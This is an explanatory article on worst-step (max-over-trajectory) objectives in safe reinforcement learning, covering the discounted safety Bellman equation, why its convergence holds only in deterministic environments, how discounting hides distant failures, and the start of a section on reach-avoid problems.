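# Worst-case and max-over-trajectory objectives in safe reinforcement learning, and why Q-learning for them needs a deterministic environment

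## What does it mean to train an agent on its worst step?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a number after each one. Ordinarily the agent learns to make the sum of those numbers as large as possible. Safe reinforcement learning also requires it to avoid certain failures, such as driving a robot into a wall or letting a power converter overshoot its voltage. One family of methods scores a whole run of behaviour by its single worst step instead of the sum, and trains the agent to make that step as mild as possible. When the numbers are costs, this score is the maximum cost over the run, or trajectory, so it is called a max-over-trajectory objective. Q-learning, the standard learning algorithm, adapts easily to this objective when each action has one fixed result, but loses its guarantee when results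 are random.

### The usual objective

A reinforcement learning problem has a set of states, which describe the agent's situation (a drone's position and speed, for example), and a set of actions. At each step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Together, the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. An environment is deterministic if the state and action together determine the next state and the cost, and stochastic otherwise.

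The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state; a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to several. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, whose probability is the product of all the chances along the way:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

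Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The cumulative return of the trajectory is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite over an endless run and makes early rewards count for more. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the example of a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps, which is worth $0.99^{15}$, or 0.86, at $\gamma = 0.99$. We can also interpret the discount as a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends after each step, and this interpretation matters a good deal for worst-step objectives.

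To choose well, an agent needs to know what an action is worth in the long run. The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An agent that knows all the Q-values need only pick the action with the highest one in each state, which is the greedy policy. The Q-values satisfy a Bellman equation, meaning an equation that gives the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

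$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

$R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. The derivation relies on the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, which lets the equation replace everything that might happen after $s'$ with one average. The expected value of a maximum is not, in general, the maximum of the expected values, so the same replacement can fail for a maximum when the environment is random.

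One can solve the equation by starting from a guess and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right-hand side. Each replacement is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error over all states to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. With $\gamma = 0.9$, twenty-two rounds cut the error to under a tenth of its initial size. The guesses therefore converge to a single fixed point, whatever the starting guess.

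This procedure needs the transition probabilities, which the agent usually lacks. Q-learning manages with experience. After each observed step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent nudges its estimate towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b).$$

The target $y$ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the next state. The learning rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate toward $y$. With a separate table entry for each state and action, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers the learning rate on a suitable schedule. The data can come from any policy, including a poor exploratory one.

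Murphy gives an example with three states in a row, an exit at each end, a reward of 1 for leaving at the bottom, and $\gamma = 0.9$. All estimates start at zero, and each update replaces the old estimate with its target. In the first episode the agent happens to leave at the bottom, and the value of "down" in the bottom state becomes 1. In the next episode the value of "down" in the middle state becomes 0.9, and an episode later the value of "down" in the top state becomes 0.81. Information about the reward spreads backwards by about one state per episode. Worst-step methods need information about a disaster to spread backwards in the same way.

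### What a sum conceals

Suppose that each step carries a cost, and compare two trajectories of five steps.

| Costs | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose one trajectory has step costs of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and another has 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, where a cost of 1 is a scratch and a cost of 4 is a crash. An agent that minimises the sum prefers the crash, because the total is 4 rather than 5. An agent that minimises the maximum prefers the scratches, because the worst step has a cost of 1 rather than 4. Discounting widens the gap between the sums because the crash comes last. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are about 4.10 for the scratches and 2.62 for the crash.

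Raising the penalty for a crash doesn't fully solve the problem. With a penalty of 40, the sum ranks these two trajectories correctly, but without discounting, enough scratches will exceed any finite penalty, so forty-one scratches still count as worse than one crash. Reward can also outweigh a violation. The Alignment Newsletter, summarising 2019 work by Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, observed that an ordinary agent will break a constraint now if doing so brings more reward later.

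Adding up costs is right for fuel, time and money, because a litre of fuel saved at one step makes up for a litre wasted at another. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, contrast these costs with those of a robot moving through tight spaces, where each state has a cost for lack of clearance. One state with far too little clearance makes the whole route infeasible, however much room there is elsewhere. The same pattern occurs outside safety. Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, consider communication networks, where the narrowest link limits the flow along a route, so the right score is the smallest reward along it.

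An undiscounted sum of costs can be infinite for every policy, which makes it useless for comparing them. In *Optimal Control With Maximum Cost Performance Measure*, Komaee considers a power converter that a controller regulates by opening and closing a switch. The output voltage never stops rippling around its target, so the total error over an endless run is infinite even for a good controller. The largest error is still finite, so it can be used to compare controllers.

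### Why a budget on total cost has the same weakness

The standard approach in safe reinforcement learning keeps rewards and costs apart. A constrained Markov decision process asks for the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

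Algorithms usually handle the constraint with a multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Extra reward then can't make up for cost beyond the budget, but low cost at one step can still offset high cost at another. Because the constraint is on expected cost, lucky runs can also offset unlucky ones.

With a budget of 0.5 and no discounting, a policy that incurs no cost in 99 runs out of 100 and a single cost of 50 in the other passes, because its expected total is 0.5. A policy that incurs a harmless 0.2 at each of five steps in every run fails, because its total is 1. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, note that even an optimal solution of the constrained problem can contain trajectories that violate the safety condition. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement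 Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. The average also runs over starting states, so some of them can remain unsafe while safer ones bring the average down, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out.

This objection applies only to positive budgets. If costs are never negative and the budget is exactly zero, the expected total can meet the budget only if every step has zero cost with probability one. In practice, people use positive budgets when a zero budget is unachievable or too hard to train against.

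A more direct response is to constrain each step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the cost of every transition instead of the total cost, though its guarantee still applies to the expected cost at each step. Limiting the cost of the worst step in a trajectory is equivalent to limiting the cost of every step, because the largest cost is below a threshold exactly when all the costs are.

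### Margins and costs

Papers in this area disagree about signs, and the same formula can mean opposite things in two of them. The convention here is the one that Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use. Each state has a safety margin $g(s)$, which is at least 0 when the state is acceptable and negative when it is a failure. For a robot that must keep half a metre from every wall, $g$ could be the distance to the nearest wall minus 0.5. The agent maximises the smallest margin on its trajectory. Equivalently, with cost $c = -g$, it minimises the largest cost, because

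$$\max_t c(s_t) = -\min_t g(s_t).$$

If the original costs are tolerated up to a level $b$, the margin is $b$ minus the cost. With a tolerance of 2, the scratches in the table above have margins 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the crash trajectory has margins 2, 2, 2, 2, −2, so only the crash trajectory contains a failure.

The states with a negative margin form the failure set. The safe set contains the states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever, so it excludes some states that are not in the failure set. For example, a car one metre from a wall at high speed has not failed yet, but it is outside the safe set if it cannot brake in time.

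### Three meanings of "worst case"

The cost of the worst step in a trajectory is $M = \max_t c(s_t)$. When the trajectory is random, $M$ is random too, so "make the worst step as mild as possible" can mean at least three things, and authors do not always say which one they intend.

One can average the worst step over runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[M].$$

Zhang and colleagues minimise this quantity for their robot. It is the value at the worst step of each trajectory, averaged over random trajectories.

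One can ask how often the worst step is unacceptable, for some threshold $b$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(M > b).$$

With $b = 0$ under the convention above, this is the probability of ever entering the failure set. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims for this type of guarantee, keeping the largest cost in a trajectory within its limit with high probability.

Or one can take the worst step under the worst possible luck:

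$$\max\{\,M(\tau) : p_\pi(\tau) > 0\,\}.$$

In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) define the worst-step cost as the largest cost over all states that the policy has any chance of reaching. Rao and colleagues arrive at a similar objective by treating the disturbance as an opponent who sees the agent's action and then picks the most harmful response.

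Each of these three readings can have a different best policy. Suppose the threshold is 3 and policy A always has a worst step of 4. Policy B has a worst step of 1 in 90% of runs and 10 in the rest. Policy C has a worst step of 0 in 95% of runs and 50 in the rest.

| Policy | Expected worst step | Chance that it exceeds 3 | Worst step under worst luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | **4** |
| B | **1.9** | 0.1 | 10 |
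| C | 2.5 | **0.05** | 50 |

B is best on the average, C on the probability of failure, and A under the worst luck. Each of these rankings is reasonable. An average makes sense if costs measure damage on a scale where two dents are twice as bad as one. If failure is all or nothing, its probability is the natural measure, and the difference between 10 and 50 doesn't matter. Guarding against the worst luck gives the firmest assurance, but it gives a one-in-a-billion outcome the same weight as a likely one, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues concede that their version can be pessimistic.

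If $M$ stays at or below $b$ even with the worst luck, then the chance of exceeding $b$ is zero and the expected worst step is at most $b$. Inference in the other direction is weak. If costs are never negative, the chance of reaching $b$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_\pi[M]/b$, by Markov's inequality. For policy B this bound is 0.63, but the true chance is 0.1.

If the starting state is fixed and both the policy and the environment are deterministic, only one trajectory is possible, so $M$ is a single number $m$. Its average and its worst-case value are then both $m$. The probability that $M$ exceeds $b$ is 1 if $m > b$ and 0 otherwise, so all three measures give the same answer about whether the policy exceeds the threshold, but the probability doesn't show how far $m$ is above or below it. Papers on deterministic systems can therefore refer to "the" worst case without ambiguity. A deterministic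 environment is not enough by itself, because $M$ can still be random if the starting state is random or if the policy is, as when it steps off a ledge one time in a hundred.

Some authors also use "worst case" to mean a percentile of the total cost across runs. This measure describes unlucky runs, but it still sums the cost over the steps of each run.

### Origins in control theory

The idea of minimising a maximum is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In control theory, Barron and Ishii analysed the problem in *The Bellman equation for minimizing the maximum cost* (1989), and Barron published a paper on differential games with maximum cost in 1990. Most of this early work treated systems that evolve in continuous time, where the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation. Komaee later worked out the discrete-time version for deterministic systems, in which a maximum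 replaces the sum in the Bellman equation. Kröner, Picarelli and Zidani studied systems driven by noise in *Infinite Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control Problems with Running Maximum Cost* (2018), with an objective based on the running maximum, the largest cost met so far.

Reachability analysis arrived at the same quantity from a different question. An engineer who wants to certify an aircraft or a robot asks from which states it can avoid failure at all. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability answers by computing, for every state, the best achievable worst margin. Without disturbances this is

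$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The safe set is then the set of states where $V(s) \ge 0$, so a requirement about infinitely many future steps can be checked from the value of the agent's current state. The size of $V(s)$ also measures how much safety margin the best policy leaves.

Computing it is difficult. The classical method lays a grid over the state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At a hundred points per variable, six variables already need a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of the grid method at about six dimensions, and a walking robot can easily have three times as many. Reinforcement learning with neural networks routinely handles problems of that size, but its algorithms assume that the objective is a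 sum of rewards. To get around this, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues proposed the safety Bellman equation in 2019, a discounted equation for the worst margin that Q-learning can use.

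## How does Q-learning change when the sum becomes a minimum?

Q-learning uses the sum of rewards only in the Bellman equation. Replacing that sum with a minimum makes the worst step the objective, but the new equation has many solutions, and most of them are wrong. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy et al., 2019) removes the wrong solutions with a special form of discounting. With this discounting, a disaster far enough ahead no longer makes a state count as unsafe.

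### A minimum in the Bellman equation

Suppose the environment is deterministic, and let $s'$ be the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$. The worst margin on a trajectory is either the margin now or the worst margin later:

$$\min_{t\ge 0} g(s_t) = \min\Big\{g(s_0),\ \min_{t\ge 1} g(s_t)\Big\}.$$

The agent can't change $g(s_0)$. It can only choose where to go next, and from $s'$ the best worst margin it can still achieve is $V(s')$. Raising $V(s')$ never lowers the minimum, so the best action is the one that leads to the highest $V(s')$. Hence

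$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

If the current margin is 2 and the two available actions lead to states worth 1 and −3, the current state is worth 1. If the current margin were 0.5, the current state would be worth 0.5, however good the next state was.

If a state has a margin of 1 and its only action leads back to the same state, the agent stays there forever and the correct value is 1. But the equation for this state is $V = \min\{1, V\}$, which every number up to 1 satisfies.

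The correct value function is always the largest solution. If we follow the actions that any solution ranks best, the equation guarantees $V(s_t) \le g(s_t)$ and $V(s_t) \le V(s_{t+1})$ at every step, so the value at the start can't exceed any margin met on the way. Wrong solutions can therefore underestimate safety but not overestimate it. A state with a value of at least 0 is safe, but a solution can also give every state a negative value, which makes it useless.

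Control engineers who know the dynamics can avoid this problem by choosing the right starting guess. If they start with $V = g$ and apply the equation repeatedly, the estimates can only fall, and they stop at the correct values. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out that the method depends on this starting guess. In the loop above, a starting guess of 0 never changes. A neural network makes the problem worse because its initial outputs are arbitrary and training it on one state changes its outputs for others. Once the estimates around a closed loop of states are too low, the update cannot raise them.

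A fixed time limit also removes the ambiguity, because the value at the last step is the margin and one can work backwards from there. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses such a limit and needs no discount to converge. When safety must hold over an unlimited future, there is no last step to start from.

### How to discount a minimum

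Ordinary Q-learning has a single solution because it multiplies the future value by $\gamma$. Doing the same inside the minimum gives $V(s) = \min\{g(s), \gamma \max_a V(s')\}$. This equation also has a single solution, but it is a bad one because it gives $V = 0$ both for the loop with a margin of 1 and for a loop with a margin of 100.

Akametalu and colleagues trace the fault to the sign of the margins. Discounting is supposed to make later steps matter less, but multiplying a positive margin by $\gamma$ makes it smaller, and so more likely to be the minimum, the later it comes. Negative numbers behave properly, because multiplying by $\gamma$ makes them milder. The 2018 paper therefore subtracts an upper bound $L$ from every margin, discounts the differences, which are never positive, and adds $L$ back at the end:

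$$V(s) = L + \min\Big\{g(s) - L,\ \gamma\max_a\big(V(s') - L\big)\Big\}.$$

The loop with a margin of 1 now has the value 1, as it should.

Three of the four authors of the 2018 paper, Fisac among them, also worked on the 2019 paper, which used a slightly different form. Fisac (2022) explains the idea in his lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, starting from the ordinary discounted sum, which one can rewrite as

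$$r + \gamma V(s') = (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,\big(r + V(s')\big).$$

On the right-hand side, the episode ends after the current step with probability $1-\gamma$, and the agent keeps only $r$. With probability $\gamma$ it continues, and the agent gets $r$ plus whatever follows. Doing the same for a minimum gives the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

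If the episode ends now, the worst margin is the current one. If it continues, the worst margin is the smaller of the current one and the best the agent can do from the next state. For the loop with $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation is $V = 0.1 + 0.9\min\{1, V\}$, and only $V = 1$ satisfies it. Starting from a guess of −5, repeated updates give −4.4, then −3.86, and keep rising towards 1.

The two versions are closer than they look. A little algebra turns the 2019 equation into

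$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

and the 2018 equation is the same with $L$ in place of the second $g(s)$. When the episode ends, the older version credits the agent with the largest possible margin, and the newer one with the current margin. The older version's values are therefore never lower.

Both versions are optimistic, because they never underestimate the true worst margin. So a negative value proves that failure is unavoidable, but a positive value doesn't prove that the state is safe. Without discounting, by contrast, every solution is conservative, because it never overestimates the margin.

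The random-ending interpretation is also only approximate. Suppose the agent passes through a state with margin 0, then one with margin 1, and then fails permanently with margin −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the episode lasts until the failure with probability 0.81, and otherwise its worst margin is 0, so the expected worst margin is −0.81. The equation gives −0.8 for the middle state and −0.72 for the first. It counts a margin of 1 when the episode ends in the middle state, although the worst margin so far is 0. This happens because the equation averages over endings before it takes the minimum, and this order does more harm when the environment itself is random.

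### Why the updates converge

The proof that the equation has one solution is short. Write $T$ for the operation that replaces an estimate $Q$ with the right-hand side:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Let $D$ be the largest difference between any two estimates $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ over all states and actions. Their highest values in the next state $s'$, $m_1$ and $m_2$, differ by at most $D$. To see why, suppose $m_1$ is the larger and $m_1 = Q_1(s',b)$ for some action $b$. Then $Q_2(s',b)$ is at least $m_1 - D$, and $m_2$ is at least $Q_2(s',b)$.

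The next step compares $\min\{g(s), m_1\}$ with $\min\{g(s), m_2\}$. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are both below $g(s)$, the gap between them stays the same. If both are above, the gap vanishes, and if $g(s)$ lies between them, it shrinks. The term $(1-\gamma)g(s)$ is the same for both estimates and cancels, which leaves

$$|TQ_1 - TQ_2| = \gamma\,\big|\min\{g(s),m_1\} - \min\{g(s),m_2\}\big| \le \gamma\,|m_1 - m_2| \le \gamma D.$$

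So each update multiplies the largest difference by at most $\gamma$. When $\gamma < 1$, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the update has exactly one fixed point and that repeated updates converge to it from any start. When $\gamma = 1$, the argument only shows that differences don't grow. In the loop they needn't shrink, because estimates of −5 and −6 both stay unchanged.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) uses the 2019 equation to train a safety critic for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. It proves the contraction in the same steps, with an average over possible next states. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, the equation also includes an opponent who chooses the disturbance, and the proof again gives a contraction factor of $\gamma$.

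### The Q-learning update

Turning the equation into a learning rule takes one change to ordinary Q-learning. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent nudges $Q(s,a)$ towards a new target:

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_b Q(s',b)\Big\}.$$

Suppose the margin is 1, the next state is a permanent failure whose value the agent estimates at −1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The target is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. With a learning rate of 0.5, an old estimate of 0 becomes −0.4.

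The convergence theorem keeps the conditions of ordinary Q-learning, which are a table of values, endless exploration and falling learning rates. For each state-action pair, the rates must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sets of states and actions must also be finite, the margins bounded and $\gamma$ below 1. The estimates converge even in a stochastic environment, but their limit has the meaning given in the derivation only if the environment is deterministic.

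A neural network in place of the table falls outside the theorem, just as it does for sums.

### A failure that discounting hides

A simple chain shows how much the discount matters. The agent moves along a line of states with margin 1 towards a permanent failure with margin −1, and no action can prevent the failure. The true worst margin is therefore −1 starting from any state in the chain.

Let $V_k$ be the discounted value $k$ steps before the failure. The failure itself has $V_0 = -1$. Before it, the margin of 1 is never the smaller number, so

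$$V_k = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{k-1}.$$

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives $1 - V_k = \gamma(1 - V_{k-1})$. The distance from 1 starts at 2 and shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so

$$V_k = 1 - 2\gamma^k.$$

Random endings give the same answer here. The episode has probability $\gamma^k$ of lasting long enough to reach the failure, in which case it scores −1. Otherwise it scores 1.

| Steps before failure | Value at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
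|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| 6 | −0.06 | −0.88 |
| 7 | 0.04 | −0.86 |
| 20 | 0.76 | −0.64 |
| 68 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| 69 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, every state seven or more steps from the failure gets a positive value and so looks safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same happens to states 69 or more steps away. Failure is unavoidable from all of these states, but these values are the exact solution of the equation, so more training won't correct them.

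The depth of the failure matters too. If its margin is −0.1 instead of −1, the formula becomes $1 - 1.1\gamma^k$, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ even the state immediately before the failure has a positive value, 0.01. When the margin measures distance, a slight collision is a shallow failure of this kind. Designers can lengthen the horizon by giving failures a large negative margin, but the margin then no longer measures distance.

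Discounting can also change which action the agent picks. Suppose it can choose between a loop with a permanent margin of 0.5 and a path with margin 1 that fails after 20 steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the loop has a value of 0.5 and the path 0.76, so the agent takes the path and later fails. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the path has a value of −0.64, so the agent chooses the loop.

This matters in practice because engineers use the sign of the value to decide when to intervene. Fisac describes a safety filter that lets a robot take the action its task policy proposes if that action's safety value is positive. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safety policy's action. With correct values, the filter keeps the robot safe forever from any safe starting state. But suppose a road's last exit lies just before a ten-step run to a cliff. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the state past the exit has a value of 0.30, so the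 filter lets the robot drive past the exit. It intervenes only when the robot is six steps from the edge and has no way out.

Akametalu and colleagues offer a correction for their version. If the worst moment is known always to come within $\bar\tau$ steps, one can raise the threshold and accept only states whose value exceeds $L(1 - \gamma^{\bar\tau})$, which rejects every doomed state. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\bar\tau = 20$, the threshold is 0.88. This stricter test also rejects some safe states, such as the loop with a permanent margin of 0.5.

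### Raising the discount factor during training

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) proves that, for any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the true one as $\gamma$ goes to 1. But raising $\gamma$ also slows convergence. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 rounds are enough to cut the error to a tenth, but it can take as many as 230 at 0.99 and 2,302 at 0.999. Small errors in the updates can also build up to as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times their size, which is 10 times at 0.9 and 1,000 times at 0.999.

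Practitioners therefore usually start with a low $\gamma$ and raise it during training. At first the agent quickly learns about failures a few steps away. Each increase extends the horizon, and learning continues from the current estimates. This works because the update is a contraction, so it converges to the same solution from any starting estimate. At $\gamma = 1$ the equation would again have many solutions, so $\gamma$ has to stay below 1 and the horizon stays finite. At $\gamma = 0.999$, states in the chain look safe if they are 693 or more steps from the failure, which is just under 14 seconds for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second.

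### What the experiments found

Akametalu and colleagues tested their equation with known dynamics, on problems small enough to solve on a grid. In one, a controller with limited acceleration had to keep a moving point's position and speed within set bounds. This problem has an exact solution. The discounted values gave one set inside the true safe set and one containing it, and both were closer to the true set when discounting was weaker. Starting from all zeros, the discounted method came within 0.0003 of the solution it found from the usual start, while the undiscounted method failed to converge.

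Being able to start from any initial guess also saved computing time, though not consistently. Solving the problem on a coarse grid first and refining the answer cut the time on the finest grid from 1.11 to 0.24 seconds. In a three-dimensional pursuit game, the same method saved almost no time on the finest grid (351 seconds against 352). After the researchers made the evader more agile, reusing the old solution as a starting guess cut the time from 417 to 309 seconds, but after they made the pursuer more agile, it cut the time only from 301 to 297 seconds. They also gave a learning rule for unknown dynamics but left testing it to later work.

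Fisac and colleagues checked the results of Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions. They then used value learning and policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. The tests included classic control problems and the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A grid with a hundred points per dimension would need $10^{36}$ points for 18 dimensions, so the learning methods can handle much larger systems than a grid can. But exact solutions are available only for small or simple systems, so the checks against them don't cover all the systems tested.

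Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for AI alignment researchers in 2019, liked its simplicity and thought that many deep reinforcement learning algorithms should need only a one-line change to use the method. He wrote that people previously had to choose between unconstrained agents for high-dimensional problems and constrained agents for low-dimensional ones. He noted that the method doesn't reward the agent for doing a task, but suggested that the safe policy could guide exploration while another policy learns the task. He also pointed out that all of this assumes someone has specified the constraint. The method doesn't protect against failures that $g$ leaves out.

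Later results suggest that the one-line change is not always enough. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained safety values to predict whether a fixed walking policy would fail on a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They did this on flat ground, on rough ground and with balls flying at the robot. One baseline, which used the safety Bellman equation with $\gamma$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99, gave about 22% of the possible warning time and classified 49% to 60% of unsafe states as safe.

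Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the slow spread of information, because each one-step update passes information about a failure back by only one step. They also ran a one-step update with almost no discounting, and it did about as badly, which suggests that discounting isn't the main cause. Their method looks a random number of steps ahead along a recorded trajectory and combines the worst margin on the way with the estimated value at the end. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the average look-ahead to $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, so $\lambda = 0$ gives one step and $\lambda = 0.99$ gives an average of 100.

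| Method | Share of possible warning time (flat, rough, balls) | Unsafe states judged safe (flat, rough, balls) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Bellman equation, $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 | 22%, 22%, 23% | 49%, 60%, 60% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 26%, 22%, 24% | 47%, 60%, 60% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 57%, 52%, 45% | 32%, 45%, 48% |
| $\lambda = 0.99$ | 100%, 98%, 99% | 0.2%, 6%, 6% |

The method also separates convergence from accuracy, which $\gamma$ controls jointly. The update is a contraction because it uses the estimate at the end of the look-ahead only with a probability that falls with distance. Accuracy depends on $\lambda$ instead, so one can raise $\lambda$ towards 1 without losing convergence.

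The researchers tested a real G1 by pushing it and throwing balls at it. The advantage was smaller on flat ground (81% of the warning time against 62%) and large with the balls (74% against 14%). Even the better method misclassified 20% and 31% of unsafe states as safe in the two tests. Long look-aheads also make Q-learning somewhat less flexible, because the worst margin along a recorded trajectory describes the policy that produced it. The one-step update takes a maximum over actions, so it can learn about the best policy from data collected by any policy.

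### Which other operations can replace the sum?

The minimum is one case of a more general method. Cui and Yu replace the sum in the Bellman equation with any operation that suits the objective, and give sufficient conditions on the operation and the environment for the updates to converge to a globally optimal policy. Here $r \oplus v$ denotes the current reward $r$ combined with the value $v$ of what follows. The proof above shows which properties the operation needs.

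Q-learning requires that a trajectory's score can be computed from its first reward and the score of the rest. Sums, minima and maxima meet this condition. An average doesn't, because the calculation also requires the number of steps in the rest. Cui and Yu note that methods for average reward either count the steps or take the limit of an endless run.

The operation must also not magnify differences between future values, so that $|r \oplus v_1 - r \oplus v_2| \le |v_1 - v_2|$. A discount then makes the update a contraction. Multiplication violates this condition if rewards can exceed 1. For example, a reward of 2 doubles every error in the future value, and with a discount of 0.9 the error still grows by a factor of 1.8.

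Finally, a better future must never make the total worse, so $v_1 \ge v_2$ must imply $r \oplus v_1 \ge r \oplus v_2$. Otherwise, picking the best next state can be a mistake. Multiplication by a negative reward breaks this rule because it turns the best future into the worst total.

Even an operation with all three properties needs an assumption about the environment. Cui and Yu discuss two earlier methods for maximising the largest reward on a trajectory, with applications to financial derivatives and drug design. They observe that neither method can guarantee finding the best policy when transitions are random.

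Their experiments recast two standard tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and the Atari game Breakout, so that the objective is the smallest reward. The resulting policies performed competitively but used different strategies from the usual solutions. This is a modest result because both tasks already work well with a sum.

Network routing is a better application of the method, because a route can carry only as much as its smallest link. Suppose one route has links with capacities 10 and 3, and another has two links of capacity 5. The first has the larger sum, 13 to 10, but it can carry only 3 units, while the second can carry 5. Cui and Yu use the minimum to find the best single path through a network with known capacities. They also apply it to a wireless network where the agents must choose both routes and frequency bands. Earlier methods for the wireless problem learned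 from the outcomes of complete routes. Updating after each step made learning noticeably faster and more stable.

A well-chosen reward can sometimes make it unnecessary to replace the sum with a minimum. In Go, for example, the goal of winning can be written as a sum of rewards if every move but the last has a reward of zero. For reachability, *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly defines a running cost whose accumulated value is negative in exactly the states that can reach the target set. Unlike the minimum, however, the size of this value does not give the worst margin.

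In *Planning with General Objective Functions*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) studied planning in deterministic systems when the score is a function of all the rewards in a run, including functions that can't be computed one reward at a time. The smallest reward was one of their motivating examples. They gave an efficient algorithm for functions that ignore the order of the rewards and meet certain technical conditions, and proved that dropping any of the conditions makes the problem intractable in the worst case.

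## How is reaching a goal combined with avoiding failure?

A robot whose only task is to avoid failure can usually succeed by standing still. Suppose it has 2 metres of clearance where it stands, but the only way to its destination is through a doorway with 0.3 metres of clearance. Its worst margin is 2 metres if it stays put and 0.3 metres if it goes through the doorway, so a robot that maximises its worst margin stays put. If it is rewarded only for arriving, it may take a quicker route that passes through a failure. In a reach-avoid problem, the agent must reach a target set without entering the failure set first. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) extended the safety Bellman equation to this problem in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*.

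### Why two separate solutions are not enough

The reachable set contains the states from which some policy reaches the target, even if it passes through failure states on the way. Hsu and colleagues point out that the overlap between this set and the safe set can include states from which no policy reaches the target without failing first, and can leave out states from which some policy does.

The intersection of the set of states that can reach the target and the set of states that can stay safe can include too many states. For example, a robot might be at a fork, with the target on the left behind a pit and a closed room on the right. It can reach the target by going left through the pit, or stay safe forever by going right. The fork is therefore in both sets, but no single policy both reaches the target and stays safe.

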